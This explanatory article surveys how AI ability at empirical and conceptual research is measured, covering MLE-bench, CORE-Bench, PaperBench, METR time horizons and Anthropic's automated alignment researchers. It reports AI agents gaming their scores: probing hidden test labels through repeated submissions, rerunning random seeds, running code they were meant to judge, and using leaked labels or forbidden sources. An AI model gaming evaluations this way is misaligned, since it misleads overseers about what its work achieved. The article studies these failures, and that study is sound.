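# Measuring AI ability at empirical and conceptual research

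## What empirical and conceptual research are, and what it takes to measure them

AI systems now do part of the work of research, such as writing code, running experiments, proving theorems and drafting arguments. How well they do each of these tasks affects how fast AI will change science and whether people can rely on AI to help make later AI systems safe. Some of this ability is easy to measure, because a program or a known answer can show whether the work succeeded. The rest can be measured only by the opinions of experts, who often disagree.

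Empirical research produces claims that people can test by running experiments. Conceptual research deals with questions that have no accessible ground truth or agreed method, so progress comes from weighing arguments. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, contains both. A monitor, for example, is a program that reads what an AI agent does and flags sabotage. Measuring how well it works is empirical, because researchers can let agents attempt sabotage in a test environment and count how many attempts the monitor catches. Deciding what would count as an aligned system is conceptual, because no experiment settles whether it should do what its user asks, do what the user would ask after more thought, or refuse some requests whoever makes them.

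Many people expect AI to reach expert level at empirical research first. The time between that point and expert-level conceptual research is the gap.

### Why the empirical kind might come first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, the main question is whether a number improved. His standard example is the error a language model makes when it predicts internet text, and much research on making AI more capable has this form. Ordinary experimental science, which he calls "normal science", involves looser questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what to try next. In his view, people still answer these fairly well because they keep getting corrective feedback from experiments and can use mathematics for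 formal checks. He counts mathematics as normal science too, because it allows such checks. Progress is harder where these aids are weak, as in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often cannot run controlled experiments.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that experiments and formal methods can't do much to evaluate when someone has to judge it. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, along with some political debate. A forecast for 2040 has a right answer, but people have to decide whether to act on the forecast before they can check it. In alignment, he includes threat models (accounts of how an AI system could come to do harm), overall strategies, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He doesn't count proofs as conceptual, since other people can check them. He adds in a footnote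 that whether a formal definition of a concept like agency captures the ordinary idea is a conceptual question, because no proof can show that it does.

Work can move from one category to another. The proposal to have two AIs debate in front of a human judge began as pure argument and became testable as models improved. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* recommends making such a move on purpose. It proposes that researchers who audit models for alignment problems build tools for automated auditors and judge the tools by how much they raise the auditors' scores on standard test cases.

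Carlsmith expects empirical research to be easier to automate than conceptual research because it is easier to evaluate. If developers can tell good work from bad, they can train a model directly on that signal or keep adjusting the system until its work passes. Otherwise, the model may exploit the graders' biases or cheat the test, or the graders may not know how to assess its output. People have a weak record of judging conceptual work, and they often disagree widely and persistently. Alignment researchers, for example, disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

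In 2025, Carlsmith thought it was not yet clear that conceptual research would be much harder to automate in practice than empirical research. He already rated the best models above most smart undergraduates at philosophy, and he noted that argument does not have to wait for experiments to finish. Graders also need only recognise when work is as good as a top human's, which is less demanding than recognising the truth. Philosophers often agree that a paper is good while disputing its conclusion. Carlsmith's argument therefore gives a reason to expect some gap between the two, but does not establish how long it would last.

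### Why the length of the gap matters

The length matters most for plans that rely on AI to do alignment research. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, described one in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In it, AI takes over one type of task after another, and people focus on the rest. Leike wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, because the same people could then get perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much research done.

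Even a small share of work left to people limits how much AI can increase research output. If people must do a share *s* of the work and AI does the rest instantly, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*. A share of 1 percent gives a limit of 100. If weighing arguments is a fifth of alignment research (an illustrative figure) and people must still do it, the limit is 5, however good AI becomes at experiments. This assumes that extra experiments cannot replace any of the work of weighing arguments, which may be too pessimistic.

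Meanwhile the same AI would speed up research on more capable AI. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, treats the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research as the key question. Better capabilities eventually show up in benchmark scores or profits. Directly testing an alignment method for superintelligent AI would mean releasing the system and seeing whether catastrophe follows, which nobody can do safely. Safer tests exist, but they may not show whether the method would work on the real system.

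In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong while the gap lasts. The plan they consider starts with agents that do empirical alignment work. Those agents help produce the evidence that the next generation is safe, and each generation takes over more of the research. Somebody still has to judge what tests on stand-ins imply about the real system, and how strong the combined evidence is. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is not pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rest on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people and AI would both miss such errors and confidently deploy a dangerous system.

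Developers are already automating the kinds of research they can score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built automated researchers that each try to fix one alignment failure at a time. It chose failures that an objective benchmark can detect, partly because work on them is safer to automate than work that relies on fallible human judgment.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about what happens next, because automated empirical researchers could run large numbers of experiments on how to judge arguments. For instance, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do all of alignment research at top human level requires no major conceptual advance that can't be tested. If that is right, a gap of some months between automating empirical and conceptual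 research could be useful, because the AI that can already do empirical research would help close it. A gap of several years looks much worse, since people would remain the bottleneck on judgment while capabilities research sped up.

### Two objections to the division

Readers who replied to Carlsmith's essay challenged the division between empirical and conceptual research. One argued that experiments already depend on conceptual judgment about what they measure. This reader's example was how long certain neurotransmitters, chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources give about 1 millisecond and others about 10. A researcher who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements and get the same two numbers. Other methods would mostly give 10, and the researcher would probably decide that biology is messy and the answer depends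 on the method.

The reader had a simpler explanation. The 1-millisecond experiments timed how fast the chemical leaves the space between the cells. The researchers assumed that it leaves by reabsorption, but the reader believes that most of it diffuses away. Repeating the experiments will not expose that assumption, so someone has to think of it. On this view, an AI that learned only from experimental feedback would probably make a poor scientist. Companies that want AI scientists will therefore have to make their systems good at conceptual work too, which would tend to shorten the gap.

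Carlsmith replied that his definition concerns how people evaluate a claim, regardless of the thinking that produced it. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but people could test it using predictions and mathematics, so it falls outside Carlsmith's "conceptual research". Similarly, once an AI suggests that the 1-millisecond figure measures diffusion, a laboratory can plausibly check. He accepted the point about commercial pressure for work that resembles ordinary science, but did not think it covered the part of alignment that looks more like philosophy.

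The reader still objected that people can usually confirm a missing idea when an AI points it out in a paper, but nobody can confirm an AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this was much like asking an AI for a better network design, where nobody knows what else it might have suggested. That is a fair answer to his question of whether alignment is harder to automate than other fields. But the difficulty remains for measurement, because a test of whether AI notices bad assumptions can only be graded on assumptions that someone has already noticed.

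Another reader wanted to drop the categories and talk only about progress that is easy or hard to verify. The reader argued that some scientists work out the answer early from indirect hints, then gather more and more direct evidence until the doubters give in. Philosophers, on this account, have no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification ultimately matters most. He kept the categories because they show where that ease comes from, with experiments and formal methods among the most important sources.

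### Kind of work and checkability

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "conceptual". It can describe the work, which consists of weighing arguments instead of running experiments, or it can mean that the result is hard to check. These are separate axes. On the second, a checkable task is one whose result a program, a proof checker or a known answer can score cheaply and reliably. A judgment task is one that only experts' opinion of its quality can score. All four combinations exist:

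| | Checkable task | Judgment task |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly experiment | Make a monitor catch more of the sabotage attempts in a fixed test set | Design an experiment that shows whether a model is being honest |
| Mostly argument | Answer a decision theory question that has one correct answer | Decide what would count as an aligned system |

The honesty experiment comes from Bowkis and colleagues. It is hard to grade because a grader would need a trustworthy measure of honesty to compare the result with, which is what the experiment is meant to supply. Epoch AI describes a set of 407 questions like the decision theory one, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concern situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as its own copies, will do. These questions have correct answers, so they are not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, though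 they involve a kind of reasoning that philosophers do.

Tasks vary in how easy they are to check. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably judge whether a photograph contains a bus, though they cannot easily write down a rule for it. An empirical claim can also be slow to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

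Most comparisons of empirical and conceptual ability compare the top left cell of the table with the bottom right, which differ on both axes. If AI does better on the monitor than on the definition of alignment, that could be because it is weak at argument or because developers had no good signal to train on. The other two cells help separate these explanations. If checkability explains the gap, AI should do well on decision theory questions with known answers and worse at designing the honesty experiment.

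### The vocabulary of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other and with people. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude had to find ways to raise one such score, called performance gap recovered. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the student ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, the student at its best gets 80, and the student after weak teaching gets 75, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

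A human baseline is the score or completion time of skilled people on the same tasks as the AI. Anthropic compared Claude with one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude beat the human team.

A score is valid if it reflects the ability it is taken to stand for. The same experiment gives reason for doubt, since The Decoder also reports that the agents' gains in score vanished in production. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems with a gradable outcome, and that the bottleneck is now designing evaluations. That design requires choosing what to measure, which is largely a matter of judgment.

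When no program can score the work, graders use a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) used a detailed rubric to rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Four to six people separately rated about 50 of the arguments to check reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because raters who share a background can agree on a wrong rating.

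The ceiling is the best score a perfect performer could get, given errors in the answer key or noise in the human ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in the human ratings would limit even a perfect judge of those arguments to about 85 out of 100. A model that scored 80 would therefore be only about 5 points below the ceiling.

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The 407 decision theory questions were nearly saturated by August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent right. They can still show that a new model is at least as good as Claude Fable 5 at this kind of problem, but they can barely measure how much better it is.

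## Benchmarks of machine learning engineering and paper replication

Most tests of AI at empirical research use machine learning tasks, because an agent can run the whole experiment on a computer and a program can often score the result. Four come up most often. In MLE-bench, an agent builds a model for a data science competition. In RE-Bench, it works on an open-ended engineering problem that human experts also attempted. In CORE-Bench, it has to get a published paper's code running. In PaperBench, it receives only the paper and has to write the code itself.

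### Competitions and open-ended engineering

The website Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions, in which teams compete to build the model that scores best on a given dataset and metric. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past competitions into *MLE-bench*, a test for AI agents. The tasks include predicting how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade and finding ink in ancient scrolls. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time needed to train models.

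The agent gets the description and the data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor to submit a file of predictions. A program scores the file on data the agent has not seen and works out where that score would have placed among the human teams. Medals are awarded under Kaggle's own rules. Bronze requires a place in the top 10 percent in a competition with 1,000 teams or more, and in the top 100 in one with 250 to 999 teams.

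The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Few people could match a high score, since only nine had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The comparison with people is loose because human teams often had weeks or months, and agents can use techniques that did not exist when some of the competitions ran.

In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview model with the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 16.9 percent of competitions. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools and prompts it for the next step, and AIDE was built for Kaggle. The choice of scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of competitions with AIDE but in only 4.4 and 0.8 percent with two general-purpose scaffolds. Extra attempts also helped. When o1-preview had eight tries at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1 percent of them.

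Scores have since risen a long way, but leaked answers make the highest one hard to interpret. The top entry on the leaderboard in the code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* scored 77.8 percent in February 2026, and its developers acknowledged that their agent used leaked test labels. The best entries without such a note scored 61.3 percent. OpenAI lists four competitions in which the files given to the agent give away answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and a field naming the giver reveals the outcome.

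The known leaks affect four of the 75 competitions, or 5.3 percentage points, so they can explain at most about a third of the difference between 77.8 and 61.3. The rest could come from unlisted leaks or from a better agent, since the top entry combines four models. OpenAI has put off repairs until a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks now would invalidate the existing entries.

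Contamination is a separate worry because winning solutions to these competitions are public, so a model may have learned them in training. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better on competitions whose web pages seemed familiar to it. Rewriting the descriptions to hide which competition each one came from changed its medal rate only from 8.5 to 8.4 percent. These results are good evidence that contamination did little to raise GPT-4o's scores, but they do not carry over to later models, which may have trained on more of this material.

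Many newer results can't be compared with the leaderboard. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.7 percent, which is six medals in seven competitions. It selected the seven from the 22 easiest and ran its agent once on each. *Praxist* (2026) ran all 75 competitions but declines to compare its scores with the public ones because the run conditions differ.

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) has seven open-ended research engineering tasks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) notes that on most of them the agent can call a scoring function that returns its exact score, so it can try a change, check the score and keep whatever helps. MLE-bench agents get less feedback, because their checking tool only checks whether a submission has the right format.

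Wijk and colleagues compared agents with human experts at several time budgets. The agents did better when time was short, but the experts overtook them when both had more time. A test with a single time limit could therefore have shown either group ahead, depending on the limit.

That result is for models from 2024. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, included RE-Bench among the tasks it used for its original estimates of time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that even the updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

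### Rerunning published code

Siegel and colleagues' *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences using each paper's own code. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a short description file for each of 45 papers. It must install the right software, run the code, and answer questions about the output whose answers are already known. The first agent built for the task got 60 percent right at the easiest level. At the hardest level, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models under the same conditions, recorded 35.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7 percent for GPT-5.

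The benchmark then went from difficult to solved within days, without any change in the model. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42.2 percent with CORE-Agent, the scaffold supplied by Siegel and colleagues. Nicholas Carlini ran the same model with Anthropic's coding tool, and the page for *Claude Code* lists 77.8 percent, or 16 more papers out of 45. The first score was therefore well below what the model could do. Some of the remaining failures were grading errors. After three days of checking, the leaderboard's maintainers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the test was finished.

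In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the agents' logs to see what the scores had been measuring. They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answers in the key and unsolvable questions. They also found that 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file already in the folder. These flaws had been hard to spot earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

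The once-difficult test remained easy for several agents after it was repaired. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right and several other agents missed only one. The high scores also did not depend on the choice of fields. When Nadgir and colleagues tried 19 tasks mostly from physics, engineering and economics, two agents scored 100 percent.

The scaffold still mattered. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 percent on the corrected set with OpenAI's coding tool but 51.3 percent with CORE-Agent, the scaffold with which Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score. Using the same scaffold for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another.

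Nadgir and colleagues also asked agents how confident they were in each answer. The agents were right 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance. A researcher using such an agent would have to check every answer or accept that some could be wrong without knowing which. Still, in a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce the results as people who worked alone. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone ran out of time after three hours.

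All of these tasks start from a paper whose code works. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for taking its papers from Code Ocean, a site that hosts research code in runnable form, because this favours projects that already reproduce. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. Another test, REPRO-Bench, was designed to include social science papers that reproduce badly. The agent has to rate, from 1 to 4, how far each paper's main findings hold up. Agents have done much worse on it, which suggests that running the code is easier for them than judging what the output means for the paper's findings.

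### Replicating a paper from scratch

In PaperBench, an agent reads a machine learning paper and writes its own program to reproduce the experiments, without looking at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the organisers of a leading 2024 conference had selected for special presentation. Graders run the program on a fresh machine, so the agent cannot simply copy the paper's numbers into its results.

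Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to write a tree-shaped rubric, since a paper can contain dozens of results and a single pass or fail would carry little information. The whole paper is at the top of the tree, the main findings are below it, and ever smaller requirements are below those. The smallest requirements, called leaves, are scored 1 or 0. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, of three types. Code development leaves check whether the program looks correct, execution leaves check whether the experiment ran, and result match leaves check whether the outcome agrees with the paper.

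Each item above the leaves gets the weighted average of the items directly below it. If those items have scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, the average is

(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

Take an invented paper with two findings. A new training method raises accuracy, and the gain disappears when one component is missing. The first finding has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1. An agent's attempt might get these grades:

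| Finding | Leaf | Type | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method raises accuracy | The code implements the method | Code development | 1 | 1 |
| Method raises accuracy | Training ran on every dataset | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Method raises accuracy | Accuracy rises as in the paper | Result match | 2 | 0 |
| Component is needed | The code can switch the component off | Code development | 1 | 1 |
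| Component is needed | Training ran without the component | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| Component is needed | The gain disappears | Result match | 2 | 0 |

The first finding scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the second scores (1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The whole paper scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4 = 0.4375, or about 44 percent.

The agent earned 44 percent without reproducing either finding. Starace and colleagues give partial credit so that PaperBench scores rise gradually as agents improve. A score therefore doesn't measure the share of a paper's results that an agent reproduced.

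Experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grade each leaf, at about $66 per paper. To check the model, they graded every leaf themselves for partial replications of five papers, and the model's grades matched theirs on about 83 percent of leaves. The model scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that is high only if a grader finds most of the true passes and rarely passes anything else. Random grading scored 0.49, and the larger o1 model scored 0.84 at more than twelve times the cost.

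An error rate of 17 percent per leaf could distort scores considerably. In the example, wrongly passing "accuracy rises as in the paper" would raise the score from 44 to 81 percent. Real rubrics average about 416 leaves, so a single mistake has much less effect, but mistakes in the same direction add up. If all leaves had equal weight and the grader misjudged 17 percent of both the met and the unmet requirements, a perfect replication would score 83 percent. An attempt that met 20 percent of the requirements would score 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 30 percent.

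The actual grader cannot have passed bad work that often, because some models averaged under 5 percent. It is harder to tell whether the grader marks down very good work, and this question matters more as agents improve.

In the first results, from April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0 percent, followed by o1 at 13.2 percent. Most of the models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1 percent.

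For a human baseline, PaperBench recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers, and only the best of the three continued after the first week. On three of the papers, the best attempts scored an average of 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for o1. As in RE-Bench, the AI started faster. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then mostly stopped improving, and people overtook it after about a day. The models tested are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how people would compare with current models.

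Cheating had a small effect on these scores. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of 646 runs had used forbidden sources, which include the original authors' code, and gave those runs a score of zero. Contamination may be a bigger problem for newer models. The original code for almost all the papers is online, and a model trained on it would not need to look it up.

Several newer benchmarks are designed to cover more of research. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to other disciplines. *ARE-bench* (2026) draws on researchers' real working sessions and files. Real sessions could be a harder test than published papers, since people often start work before deciding exactly what they want.

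### Alignment research with a numerical target

Replication tests whether an agent can reach a known result. In one experiment, Anthropic instead gave nine copies of Claude an open problem and a score to improve. The score, called performance gap recovered, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker teacher.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small public models, a weak one and a strong one, and the strong model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents, which proposed ideas, trained models and posted their findings to a shared forum, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods scored 0.75 by checking how well each of the weak model's labels fitted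 the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, then training only on the half that fitted best.

The agents worked about 800 hours in total and were free to invent methods, while the two people tuned existing ones. The result is strong evidence that agents can search cheaply for something that raises a score, but weaker evidence that they are better researchers than people per hour of work.

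Wen and colleagues then tested whether the methods worked on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which Anthropic notes is still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse. In the production test, one of the top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

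Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They couldn't see the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and learn that the new label was right if the score went up. Agents did this for the examples they were least sure about. Others trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the version that scored highest by chance. On the coding task, where the model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs instead. The researchers had predicted none of these methods. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

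A follow-up was designed to make such tricks less useful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, the agents tried to improve a small model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

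(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method scores 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore could not do well by fixing only the easiest benchmark. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden, rejected methods that made the model less capable, and had another AI read the agents' code before it ran.

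With these precautions, the gains generalised better. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved performance on the hidden benchmark, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the results did not generalise.

Cheating became rarer but did not stop. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result.

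The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted one, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

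In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This partly addresses the concern raised by the earlier failure on Claude Sonnet 4, although it covers only problems that researchers already knew how to test for.

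The two studies differ on whether agents need people to suggest research directions. In the first, agents made much faster progress when each started from a different suggestion, even a vague one. Without suggestions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. In the second, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. The second study used a newer model and gave its agents a survey of earlier work, and either could explain the difference. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and how to score it. The second result is therefore evidence about whether agents can pick promising methods, which is one part of research taste, but it doesn't show whether they can pick problems worth solving.

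### What people decide before the scoring starts

All of these benchmarks give the agent a question to work on. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of MLE-bench, noting that real AI research may have no clear problem statement and often involves finding the right data and metric. Replication removes even more uncertainty. PaperBench uses papers that reviewers admired, and the papers' authors supplied extra notes where the text was unclear. An agent that gets a different number from the paper can usually assume that it made a mistake, whereas the original researchers had to consider that their idea might be wrong.

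Deciding what to measure also happens in advance and takes a lot of work, with the PaperBench rubrics taking several weeks per paper. Anthropic's coding task shows why following the score can't replace this work. An agent that ran the programs got the right labels and so scored well. Running them was cheating only because the experiment was meant to represent a future in which people can't check the answer that way. An agent would have to think about the experiment's purpose to see that.

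The third thing these scores leave out is interpreting unclear results, such as the disappointing one on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspected that their method of reading the model's preferences was too crude, since they had tried only one. They also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. The half-point gain fits both explanations. The researchers had to judge which was more likely, because the first would justify another full-scale attempt, and the second more varied data for the agents from the start.

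## Time horizons and the trend they show

MLE-bench's medal rate and PaperBench's replication score use different units, and both benchmarks will eventually saturate. To track progress over many years, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed a common unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They measure each model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. This length is the model's time horizon, which METR usually reports at a 50 percent success rate.

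### How METR computes a horizon

The method starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score. They include the RE-Bench problems, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and it times each attempt. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half hours. If METR has no usable successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

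The model then tries each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Several people also review suspicious runs for cheating, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. Alexander Barry of METR gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note from March 2026:

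*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. The slope *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is 0 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. A computer searches for the *h* and *β* that make the recorded passes and failures most likely.

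Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 per doubling of task length, which means taking logarithms to base 2. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so *x* is −2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 percent. Other lengths work the same way:

| Time people need | Doublings above the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 88% |
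| 30 minutes | −1 | 73% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 27% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 12% |

This model has at least an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Real curves can be much flatter. In Barry's analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of just over one hour, a slope of about 0.4 per doubling.

Some tasks are variants of each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the set.

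A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the task, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours on an unfamiliar project than to what an experienced employee could do in that time.

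### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued, models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in 2030.

METR revised its task set in January 2026. The new set, TH1.1, had 228 tasks, up from 170, and more than twice as many tasks that take people eight hours or longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a harder set, TH2.

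| Published | Doubling time | Longest horizon of a public model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months, since 2019 | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 (TH1.1) | 131 days since 2023, or 89 days since 2024 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| November 2026 (TH2) | About 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours |

At the original rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026. Growth has clearly been faster, but it is harder to say by how much. With the old tasks, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days. Changing the tasks cut this to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The TH2 figure, about 110 days, lies between the two TH1.1 figures, so it supports the faster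 trend but doesn't show that growth has sped up again.

Forecasters have struggled to predict how fast time horizons grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous best model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her prediction much too conservative. The 27-hour horizon reported in November is close to that prediction, although it comes from different tasks.

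The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. AI companies have trained their models heavily in both areas, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

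### How precise the numbers are

Estimates are least certain for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. When Barry left out the public tasks, which are about 15 percent of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench problems. Barry thinks this is because the model is very good at optimisation problems, which make up a noticeable share of the long tasks, and not because it saw the five problems in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on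 them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

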